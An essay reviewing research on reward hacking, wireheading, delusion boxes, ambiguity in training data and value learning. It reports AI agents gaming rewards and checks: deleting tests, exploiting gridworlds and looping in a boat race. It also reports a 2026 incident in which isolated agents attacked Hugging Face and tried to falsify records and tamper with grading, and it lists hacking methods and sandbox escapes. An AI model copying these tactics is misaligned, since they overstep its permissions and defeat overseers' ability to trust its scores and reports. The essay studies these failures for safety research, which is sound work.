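Wireheading is the older name for tampering with the reward signal or with one's own inputs, so it covers the bucket and the altered score counter but not the bleach. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares it to a 1950s experiment in which researchers inserted an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated it, and even forgot to eat and sleep. The paper uses "reward tampering" for interference with the reward function or with the information that reaches it, and excludes cases where the agent games a reward function that works as written. According to the paper, an agent has a reason to tamper if it can and if tampering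 would raise the reward it observes. The 2021 revision adds that existing agents mostly could not do anything serious of this kind.

Most earlier theoretical work had concentrated on wireheading. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) name *Concrete Problems* as a notable exception for arguing that much more limited systems were likely to have the same kind of trouble. They describe all the cases by distinguishing the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives.

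### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives have general causes that machine-learning researchers can study, rather than each being the fault of the designer who chose it. They name six such causes.

The first source of reward hacking is partially observed goals. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. A cleaning robot, however, is supposed to make the office clean, and it can check this only through a camera that gives an imperfect view of part of the room. Designers therefore tend to reward what the robot sees. In principle, there is always a reward function over the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often depends on complicated long-term patterns and is too hard to use in practice.

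Complexity is another source of reward hacking. Just as longer programs have more bugs, a more complex agent with more strategies available is more likely to have a workable way of hacking its reward. In some versions of the video game Super Mario, for example, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this to set its own score.

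Even when a program has no bugs, its reward is computed by physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, that is part of the world in which the agent acts. Amodei and colleagues call this environmental embedding. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could physically replace the reward function, so no implementation of an abstract objective is perfectly faithful. If a person gives the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues consider this kind of tampering an especially difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

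The bleach is their example of Goodhart's law, which a LessWrong reader had already raised against using life expectancy as a goal. Bleach use is a fair measure of cleaning as long as the robot uses bleach only to clean, but rewarding bleach use changes how the robot behaves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* later studied mathematically how general the problem is. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, and the proxy and true reward rank policies differently, then the proxy is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and so useless as a goal. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but not that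 training will find it.

Feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law. An advertising system uses clicks to judge which ads are useful and shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type brings more clicks, so an ad with a short burst of popularity can become permanently dominant.

The remaining source, abstract rewards, matters most for the idea of learning values. A sophisticated reward function has to refer to concepts such as "the office is clean", and designers will probably need neural networks to learn them. But researchers had already found that tiny changes to such a network's input could change its answer. In an example from Taylor's talk, published by MIRI, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers altered the image slightly. If a learned reward function gives abnormally high rewards in even one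 direction, an agent that maximizes it may move in that direction.

So Amodei and colleagues expected agents to hack learned reward functions too. Soares had made a similar point about Hibbard's emotion recognizer, but he had to imagine both the recognizer and the machine that exploited it. By 2016 researchers could show the weakness in networks they had trained.

Amodei and colleagues concede that engineers may be able to correct these problems without much harm in simple systems. A company can detect an obvious advertising loop in testing, or replace the system after losing some revenue. But an agent that has found an easy source of high reward has no reason to stop using it, which could cause further trouble in agents that operate for a long time.

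### When closing its eyes pays

Suppose a robot has ten minutes to clean an office with four messes. It can clean one mess a minute, and at the end of each minute it loses one point for every mess it sees. If it cleans, it sees three messes after the first minute, then two, then one, then none, for a total score of −6. If it keeps its eyes closed for all ten minutes, it sees no messes and scores 0.

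| Behaviour | Score for messes the robot sees | Score for messes in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans one mess a minute | −6 | −6 |
| Stands still with its eyes open | −40 | −40 |
| Closes its eyes | 0 | −40 |

The two scores agree as long as the robot keeps its eyes open. A designer who tested the robot only with its eyes open would conclude that the reward function was accurate.

The designer might instead award one point for each mess the robot cleans. The robot then has to clean, and it earns 4 points in the first four minutes. But it can spend the fifth minute making a mess and the sixth cleaning it up, and by repeating this it finishes with 7 points. Amodei and colleagues also mention that a robot rewarded for cleaning may create work for itself.

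Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, without further information, the robot can't notice that its reward is suspiciously easy to get. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the real situation. If the true reward function could be anything, and could be distorted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

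Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The distortion also differs between the two worlds, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both and therefore behaves identically. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so an agent that earns 8 out of 10 in one world earns 2 out of 10 in the other.

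Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If the robot suspects the shower and bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the cake reward is faulty and the shower reward is real. The theorem assumes a very pessimistic case, in which the observed reward might have no connection with the true one. In practice, it implies that designers have to supply more information, such as situations in which they know the reward is accurate, or evidence about the goal from another source.

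### The proposed remedies

Amodei and colleagues suggest ten remedies for reward hacking and state a weakness for most of them.

Several proposals change the reward itself. A cap on the maximum reward would make a buffer overflow less attractive, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, which earns only the ordinary maximum of 0. A designer could also combine several rewards. Suppose sensors in the floor also count the messes, and the robot gets the lower of the two scores. Closing its eyes now earns −40, and cleaning is better again. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards at once, such as disabling the floor sensors along with the camera. Another option is to train a reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent cannot influence it. A frozen reward function cannot learn anything more, however, which may create other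 vulnerabilities.

A reward function usually has no way to respond to the potentially powerful agent it rewards. Amodei and colleagues propose making the reward function an agent too, one that would search for situations that the first system rates highly but a person rates as bad. This only works if the checking agent is more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. Amodei and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods that make neural networks resistant to altered inputs, but these address only the part of the problem that comes from such inputs.

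Other remedies are meant to stop the agent from tampering with its reward function. Engineers can test or formally verify parts of the system and isolate the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, though they cannot expect to catch every bug. If the agent plans with a model of the world, designers can score the future it anticipates instead of the present state. This lets them penalize a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it out. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug if they took it but doesn't want to become an addict. With a technique called variable indifference, the agent would maximize its reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. It is hard to ensure that the protected variables are the ones people care about and not imperfect observations of them.

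With adversarial blinding, designers would train the agent so that it cannot represent how its reward arises. Amodei and colleagues list no specific weakness for this idea or for scoring anticipated futures. But blinding fits poorly with MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which rejects methods that depend on a system not knowing something it could discover.

Finally, designers can set trip wires by leaving in a few plausible vulnerabilities, monitoring them, and stopping the agent if it uses one. Trip wires reveal hacking without preventing it, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them and do something less obvious. Researchers now use the same idea to measure hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants vulnerabilities in 89 coding tasks so that software can detect a hack without anyone having to judge whether one took place. It also tests whether agents hack less when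 the prompt reveals more about the planted vulnerability, and releases 2,225 records of agents at work.

### Environmental goals and the delusion box

All these remedies leave the agent pursuing a reward. MIRI's proposal, under the heading "generalizable environmental goals", would have the agent pursue a state of the environment instead. The proposal responds to the delusion box, a thought experiment that theorists had already studied.

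In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described a device that an agent can program to alter any of its observations. They asked which kinds of idealized agent would use it to deceive themselves. A reinforcement-learning agent would, because its reward is one of its observations and it can program the device to show the maximum reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of r without the device. It will use the device if it thinks the probability that the device exists is above 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower probabilities. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

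Ring and Orseau's second agent seeks a goal instead of reward, but it also uses the box. Its goal is defined only by its observations, and producing the right observations in the box can be quicker than achieving the goal outside it. An agent that tries to predict its inputs sets the box to produce predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from it. These arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power, but they show that giving an agent a goal is no protection if the goal is a condition on what it observes.

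Taylor and colleagues consider a system whose task is to put food in a room. People could train it by placing objects on a scale in front of a camera and labelling the readings from food as good, or by having someone press a reward button whenever there is food. These data fit both the goal of putting food in the room and the goal of making the camera, the scale and the person respond as if there were food. More elaborate sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for highly capable systems.

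Their proposal assumes that the system has already learned a detailed model of the world. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the state that the system then believes the world is in becomes the goal state G. A function φ turns every state S into a short list of numbers, its features. The utility of S is how close its features are to those of the goal:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

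The choice of φ decides whether this works. Taylor and colleagues compare three states:

- A: the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- B: the system has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- C: the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box, a virtual world that it has programmed.

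States A and B produce the same observations now, but if the system later moves the camera in B, it will see that the sandwich is a sheet of paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ to help predict future observations under whatever actions the system might take. The features of A and B will then plausibly differ, so A can get the higher utility.

This fails for C because the system can program the virtual world so that, whatever the system does, its future observations match what it would see with a real sandwich in the room. Features chosen to predict observations then need not distinguish C from A, so the delusion box earns as much utility as the sandwich. Taylor and colleagues admit that a system is unlikely to build a virtual world to avoid making a sandwich, but think this more likely when the real task is very difficult.

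They suggest a repair based on the moment just before the system enters the box, when it can still back out and see that there is no sandwich. The features of this earlier state therefore differ from those of A. If φ may change only slowly over time, the features of C must stay close to those of the earlier state, and therefore far from those of A.

As a made-up example with a single feature, suppose φ is 0 for the goal state, 1 for the real sandwich, and 9 just before the system enters the box. Without a limit on how fast it can change, φ could jump from 9 to 1 on entry, giving C a utility of −1, the same as A. If φ can change by at most 2 per step, it is still at least 7 for C, and the utility of C is at most −7. The limit has to be loose enough to allow for the arrival of a real sandwich, which also changes what the system can expect to see. It also isn't obvious what would stop φ from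 drifting towards 1 if the system stayed in the box for many steps. Taylor and colleagues call the approach worth exploring and say nobody has yet formalized or tested it.

Hibbard had proposed in 2012 that an agent compute its utility from a learned model of the environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to avoid wireheading. It acknowledges that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. But the sandwich example shows that accuracy is not enough. The system in C may correctly model itself as being in a virtual world and still assign that world a high utility, because φ does not distinguish it from the real one. The system also needs to identify the right part of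 its model, a problem close to ontology identification.

### The boat race as a test of MIRI's claim

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the entire problem of reward hacking comes from failing to specify suitable environmental goals. An experiment published five months after their agenda is a good test of that claim.

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (21 December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described how OpenAI had trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

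The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the result to a problem with reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means the reward is based on the change in some measure of the agent's position, so the rewards over a loop back to the starting point add up to zero. Points for targets that reappear are not potential-based.

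The boat hit the targets and the game counted them correctly, so the agent didn't fool a sensor or tamper with the score counter. If OpenAI had given the agent a utility function over the true state of the game that valued every target hit, the agent would have had the same reason to stay in the lagoon. The same is true of the bleach example, because the amount of bleach a robot uses is a fact about the environment.

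Finishing the race is also an environmental goal, which OpenAI failed to specify. But if the claim covers such cases, it means little more than that reward hacking happens when people specify the wrong goal. Taylor and colleagues probably meant something narrower, since the sentence before the claim describes reward hacking as an AI system taking control of the physical mechanism that dispenses reward and altering it. Taylor's talk, as published by MIRI, also presents environmental goals as a way to prevent a system from seizing its reward signal. Objects that meet a definition in a useless way, such as a toxic sandwich, are a separate topic in the talk. The claim is reasonable for this narrower problem but doesn't hold for reward hacking as Concrete Problems defines it.

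Even in the narrow case, the system has to learn φ and then search for states whose features are as close as possible to those of the goal. This kind of search finds the errors in a learned reward function, so the warning in Concrete Problems about abstract rewards also applies to environmental goals.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward function from many similar games. For the boat, a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. OpenAI also recognised that learned rewards have faults of their own. An agent trained on racing games that barely penalise leaving the road might treat doing so as harmless when much more is at stake. If a neural network infers the reward function, it may assign high reward to situations that correspond to no reasonable goal.

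### Evidence from recent systems

*HARVE* (2026) addresses the hacking of learned rewards, a problem that both Concrete Problems and OpenAI's post anticipated. It works on reward models, which are trained to predict human judgments. The method starts with pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a weakness in the model. Where the model scores the hacked answer higher, the method finds the directions in which the model's internal representations of the two answers differ. It then removes those directions from the weights that produce the final score, without retraining the model. Because the method needs examples of hacked answers, it is best suited to kinds of hacking that people have already found.

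In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. They compared the observed reward with a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, which is consistent with the model exploiting the bucket. Another model scored 5.01 on both.

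In a simplified version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares instead of going around the track. Its hidden reward was 12.66, compared with 48.42 for a model that completed laps. This behavior is limited evidence of reward hacking, because GPT-5-mini may not have understood the task. Çağatan and Zhao had not told the models the objective or the reward structure, and GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 9.43, lower than its hidden reward. When they told a third model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half that of the best model, which had not received that instruction.

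Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more relevant to the 2016 predictions. They trained open models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, while the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They explain that the models were competent enough from the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models within this range, different prompts and more encouragement to explore did not change the pattern.

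In software engineering, passing hidden tests often serves as a proxy for a correct repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes training environments that researchers build from real problems in public code repositories. The agent receives an old version of the code and a description of the problem, and earns reward if its version passes the tests. Known hacks include deleting or changing tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. An agent may also search the environment for the original repair, which can remain there because researchers usually copy a whole repository and reset it to an earlier date.

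A much larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

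OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check the records of their work and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

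The agents explored three ways around the check: replacing the target program with one they could break into, falsifying the records of their actions, and tampering with the grading process. Falsifying records is a way to fool a sensor, and tampering with the grading is an attack on the reward signal. METR found no general method of deceiving the scorer that had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period it examined. Even so, the agents' attempts went far beyond what Everitt and colleagues thought existing agents could do in 2021.

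The score came from an evaluation, not a training run, so it was not strictly a reward. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The incident may not be isolated. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

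The incident also bears on two of the remedies proposed in 2016. Amodei and colleagues said careful engineering would sometimes miss gaps, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents missed one, a channel in a shared system for installing software. OpenAI also hadn't told the agents how it would score them. Adversarial blinding would go further and train an agent to be unable to represent that information. These agents could still investigate, so not knowing how the scorer worked gave them a reason to attack a company that might have the answer.

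## Gaps in the training data: noticing what examples leave open

A system can also learn the wrong goal from examples that people have labelled correctly. Several rules may fit the same examples, and the system may learn one that nobody intended. Its results in training will not reveal the error, because the intended rule would have produced the same results.

Soares applied this to values. Suppose a training set rates real cases of happy people highly and real cases of pointless suffering low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system with that rule might build animatronic figures, which Hibbard's smile recognizer would also have encouraged. A programmer could prevent this by including animatronic figures with low ratings, but might never think to do so because the point seems too obvious to mention.

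Soares and Fallenstein meant ambiguity identification to catch such gaps. They suggested that the system ask its operators about cases that resemble the training data but differ on the point in doubt. A system trained on examples of happy people, for instance, might ask about a smiling figure without a brain.

The system also has to choose which questions to ask, since any set of examples leaves a great deal open. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have long since lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the system may not. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a simpler criterion, but neither an account of that learning nor such a criterion existed.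 The problem is also somewhat circular, because a system needs some idea of what people care about before it can tell which questions are worth their time.

### The tank story

Soares illustrates the problem with a story about a neural network and tanks, as do Taylor and colleagues, and both papers cite a 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. In Soares's version, the network had to tell woods with hidden tanks from empty woods, while in Taylor and colleagues' version it had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In both, one group of pictures was taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the network learned to recognize brightness.

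The tank story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, finds that they contradict one another, and traces the idea to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Even the 1992 article that *Detecting Tanks* quotes introduces the story as a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* accepts that such errors happen but recommends using real cases. Taylor and colleagues give one in a footnote, although it too is second-hand. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

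The tanks are still useful as a thought experiment, which Yudkowsky (2015) uses in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* to show that asking questions is not enough. A system would probably learn brightness first, because it is a simple rule. It might then try to find the exact boundary by showing the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, not knowing what the system was testing, would answer "not a tank" every time, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures count as tanks. Yudkowsky wanted the system to notice instead that the user might have meant something else entirely. One of his suggestions was to block the rule the system has already learned and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

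### KWIK learning

Taylor and colleagues cite the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework as the precedent for their guarantee of zero significant mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh designed the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), mainly for learners whose own actions affect which examples they see next.

The learner starts with a set H of candidate rules. An opponent secretly picks one of them, h*, as the correct rule, and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input x, the learner can either give an answer, which must lie within a small distance ε of the correct answer h*(x), or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and see the correct label, possibly with some noise. A single inaccurate answer fails the run. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and there must be a limit on how many times the learner can output ⊥.

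If H is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can keep every rule that agrees with the labels so far, answer when all the remaining rules give the same answer, and ask for a label otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

In the tank example, suppose the training data contain only Soviet tanks on sunny days and American tanks on cloudy days. Two rules fit these data, one based on the type of tank and the other on brightness.

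| | Sunny picture | Cloudy picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet tank** | Both rules give "Soviet". The learner answers. | Tank type gives "Soviet" and brightness gives "American". The learner asks. |
| **American tank** | Tank type gives "American" and brightness gives "Soviet". The learner asks. | Both rules give "American". The learner answers. |

One question is enough. If a person labels a sunny picture of an American tank "American", the learner can reject the brightness rule and classify all four kinds of picture.

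The guarantee does not require new pictures to resemble the training pictures, because an opponent chooses the inputs. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned about the classifier, much as spammers change their messages to get past filters. They also considered conformal prediction, in which a system outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one about, say, 95% of the time. Such a system would leave out the correct label about 50 times in 1,000 decisions, and they were concerned with settings where a single error could be highly undesirable.

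A learner that never guesses can need a very large number of questions. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if certain features, out of n, are all present. Li and colleagues show that an algorithm allowed to make mistakes can learn which features matter after at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2 to the power n/2. With 40 features, the first makes at most 41 mistakes, and the second may need roughly a million questions.

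Noise also increases the number of labels the learner needs. If people label a picture inconsistently, the learner has to estimate how likely they are to call it a tank, which is like estimating the bias of a coin. Li and colleagues give a bound of (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) questions. To get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, the learner needs up to 185 labels for one picture. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms existed in 2016 only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few variables, and not for neural networks.

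KWIK learning also assumes that one of the candidate rules is right. Suppose the user actually cares about whether a tank is damaged. Once the learner has eliminated brightness, tank type is its only remaining rule. It then classifies every picture without requesting another label, so it never receives one that would reveal the error. The assumption is strong for human values, because the designers must have included the correct values among the candidates. A variant of KWIK that relaxes the assumption can need exponentially many labels even for linear rules.

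In her 2016 talk, published by MIRI, Taylor described an attempt to get by with less. The system starts with a prior Q, the probabilities it gives to different rules before it sees any data. Some unknown prior P is the correct one. Taylor assumed only that Q contains a "grain of truth", meaning that for every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

With k = 100, the system must assign at least 0.2% probability to a rule whose correct probability is 20%. She reported initial results suggesting that a system could do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some kinds of learning, but the work was unfinished.

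### Distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as a general one about data rather than one about values. Engineers train a model on one distribution of inputs and labels, p₀, and people then use it on a possibly different one, p*. Engineers usually have many labels from p₀ but few or none from p*. Speech recognizers that fail on noisy recordings are often highly confident in their errors, and a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. The aim is a model that often performs well on p* and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

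A common approach assumes covariate shift. The inputs x may become more or less frequent, but the relation between inputs and labels y stays the same:

p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Engineers can then estimate performance on p* by giving each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose noisy speech makes up 10% of the training data and 90% of the speech in use, and the recognizer mishears 2% of words in clean speech and 30% in noisy speech. Its error rate on the training data is 4.8%. Noisy examples get a weight of 9 and clean ones a weight of 1/9, which gives an estimated error rate of 27.2% in use. The estimate becomes unreliable when p₀ and p* are far apart, because a few examples then get very large weights.

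Nobody can check the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new setting. Suppose a robot learns on factory floors that a harsh cleaner is right for a certain stain, then moves to an office where that cleaner would ruin the carpet. If x describes only the stain, then p(y|x) has changed. Engineers can't discover this from pictures of stains in the office, however many they collect, because the pictures don't show which cleaner is correct. Amodei and colleagues consider this especially worrying for safety, since the system could fail silently.

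The tank example shows that the assumption would not be enough even if it held. A tank's type doesn't depend on the weather, so p(y|x) is the same in both settings. But the training data contain no American tanks in the sun, and reweighting the existing examples can't supply them.

Amodei and colleagues discuss several alternatives. Engineers can train a model on many distributions and hope that it works on a new one, an approach that one of them had found to work for speech. Engineers can also try to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data by making assumptions about how its errors behave. This may be possible even when accurate predictions are not, because the method then only has to detect that the error rate is high.

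Their proposed experiment requires much less than KWIK. Researchers would train a speech recognizer on a standard data set and try to make it well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, without harming its original performance. A recognizer is well calibrated if, of the words it transcribes with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. It can still make many errors, as long as its confidence reflects them. But researchers could try this on the neural networks they already had, which they couldn't do with KWIK.

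The question a system would ask a person also changed between the 2014 agenda and Concrete Problems. Soares wanted the system to ask what people care about. The speech recognizer in Concrete Problems needs to know what somebody said, which has a correct answer whether or not anyone asks. Concrete Problems adds that there may be no time to ask, and that with a complicated output it may not be clear what to ask. An agent might instead collect better evidence, for example by moving closer to the speaker. That works for a misheard word, but listening more closely would not tell the agent whether people value figures without brains.

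### Conservative concepts

Gaps in the training data are more dangerous when a system makes things than when it only classifies the cases it is given, because it can search for cases that nobody has seen before. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. They would like fairly average ones, but the simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper and easier to produce.

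Making the concept as narrow as possible doesn't work either. The system would then accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, and since it could not copy any of them exactly, it would report that it was unable to make a screwdriver. A conservative concept lies in between. It may exclude some good objects, but it should not include bizarre ones.

Making the object that the classifier is most confident about would have the same problem as maximizing a learned reward function. Taylor and colleagues also consider training a second network to distinguish new screwdrivers from the examples, so that the first network learns to make convincing ones. This may be too strict, since the second network could reject every new screwdriver because the system lacks the exact shade of paint used on the examples.

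Their more promising suggestion is to define the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. If one plausible rule requires only the right shape and another also requires a normal size, the tiny screwdriver satisfies only the first. It is therefore ambiguous, and the system doesn't make it. This reduces the problem to ambiguity identification, so KWIK's difficulties with large sets of rules apply here too. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative concepts" formed a natural category.

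### Goal misgeneralization

A later experiment deliberately created a gap like the one in the tank story. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through automatically generated levels. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

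Goal misgeneralization is this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from what happened in OpenAI's boat race, where the game awarded points for the wrong thing. The CoinRun reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. (Whether the agent had formed an objective of its own is a separate question, since a mere habit of running right would look much the same.)

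When the researchers placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the failure became less common. Those levels supplied the missing examples, as a sunny picture of an American tank would. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had created the gap themselves, whereas the 2014 problem was to have the system find the gap.

### Whether language models ask

With language models, the gap is often in the instruction. A person's request may fit several readings, and the model can ask which one they meant. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete queries into three categories: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Stating an assumption is often good enough for a written answer, which the person can correct, but it offers less protection when the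 agent takes an action that is hard to undo.

Language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it, according to the subtitle of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompting did not solve this problem in their experiments. Models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

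Li, Wu and Meng therefore train the model with two rewards. The first depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply helped, by comparing the log-probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer with and without the reply. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. A question about the wind would presumably gain nothing, so this reward partly answers Soares's worry about useless questions. However, the method needs training queries for which people already know the correct answer and whether the query is ambiguous, whereas Soares was worried about ambiguities that the programmers had missed.

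Training seems to help. *CLEAT* (October 2026) reported an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set. An agent could score 100% on this measure by asking every time, so the test also includes fully specified instructions and measures how often the agent correctly judges whether to ask. The trained agent was right 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. It still failed to ask about roughly one vague instruction in seven, far short of the guarantee Taylor and colleagues had in mind.

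*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working through a task together seldom asked directly about ambiguous wording. Much of the ambiguity seemed to come from deliberate brevity, and more detail would not have helped them finish the task. Language models sometimes did ask about such wording, so a high rate of questions is not good in itself.

*LHAW* (2026) studied longer tasks in which agents could question a simulated user, and found that they sometimes asked too much and sometimes too little. Among trials where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of those where they failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks could also have led to both the poor questions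 and the failures. The percentages also depend on the judgement of another language model, which assessed the questions. Even when the user could supply the missing details, the agents performed worse than they did with complete instructions.

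## Learning objectives from human behaviour

People can show what they want as well as answer questions about it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers their reward function from their behaviour, assuming that their actions maximise that reward or come close. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in 2000. By 2016 researchers had used IRL to fly a helicopter autonomously with human-level skill, as Taylor and colleagues note, so this form of value learning already worked on some narrow tasks.

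### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose someone can eat at a café or a bakery, and chooses the café. A reward of 10 for the café and 5 for the bakery would explain the choice. So would 10 and 9, or 0 for both, since neither choice is a mistake when the rewards are equal. The basic requirement in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that no alternative would have earned more reward than the observed behaviour, and many reward functions usually meet it.

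The differences matter once circumstances change. If the café moves and the longer walk takes 3 points off its reward, a person with rewards of 10 and 5 still goes there, because 7 is more than 5. A person with rewards of 10 and 9 switches to the bakery. An observer can settle some of the ambiguity by watching people in more environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that some of the ambiguity is also harmless. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

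An algorithm still needs some way to choose among the reward functions that remain. Early ones picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the largest margin. Later ones mostly assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose an action a with probability

P(a) ∝ e^(αV(a))

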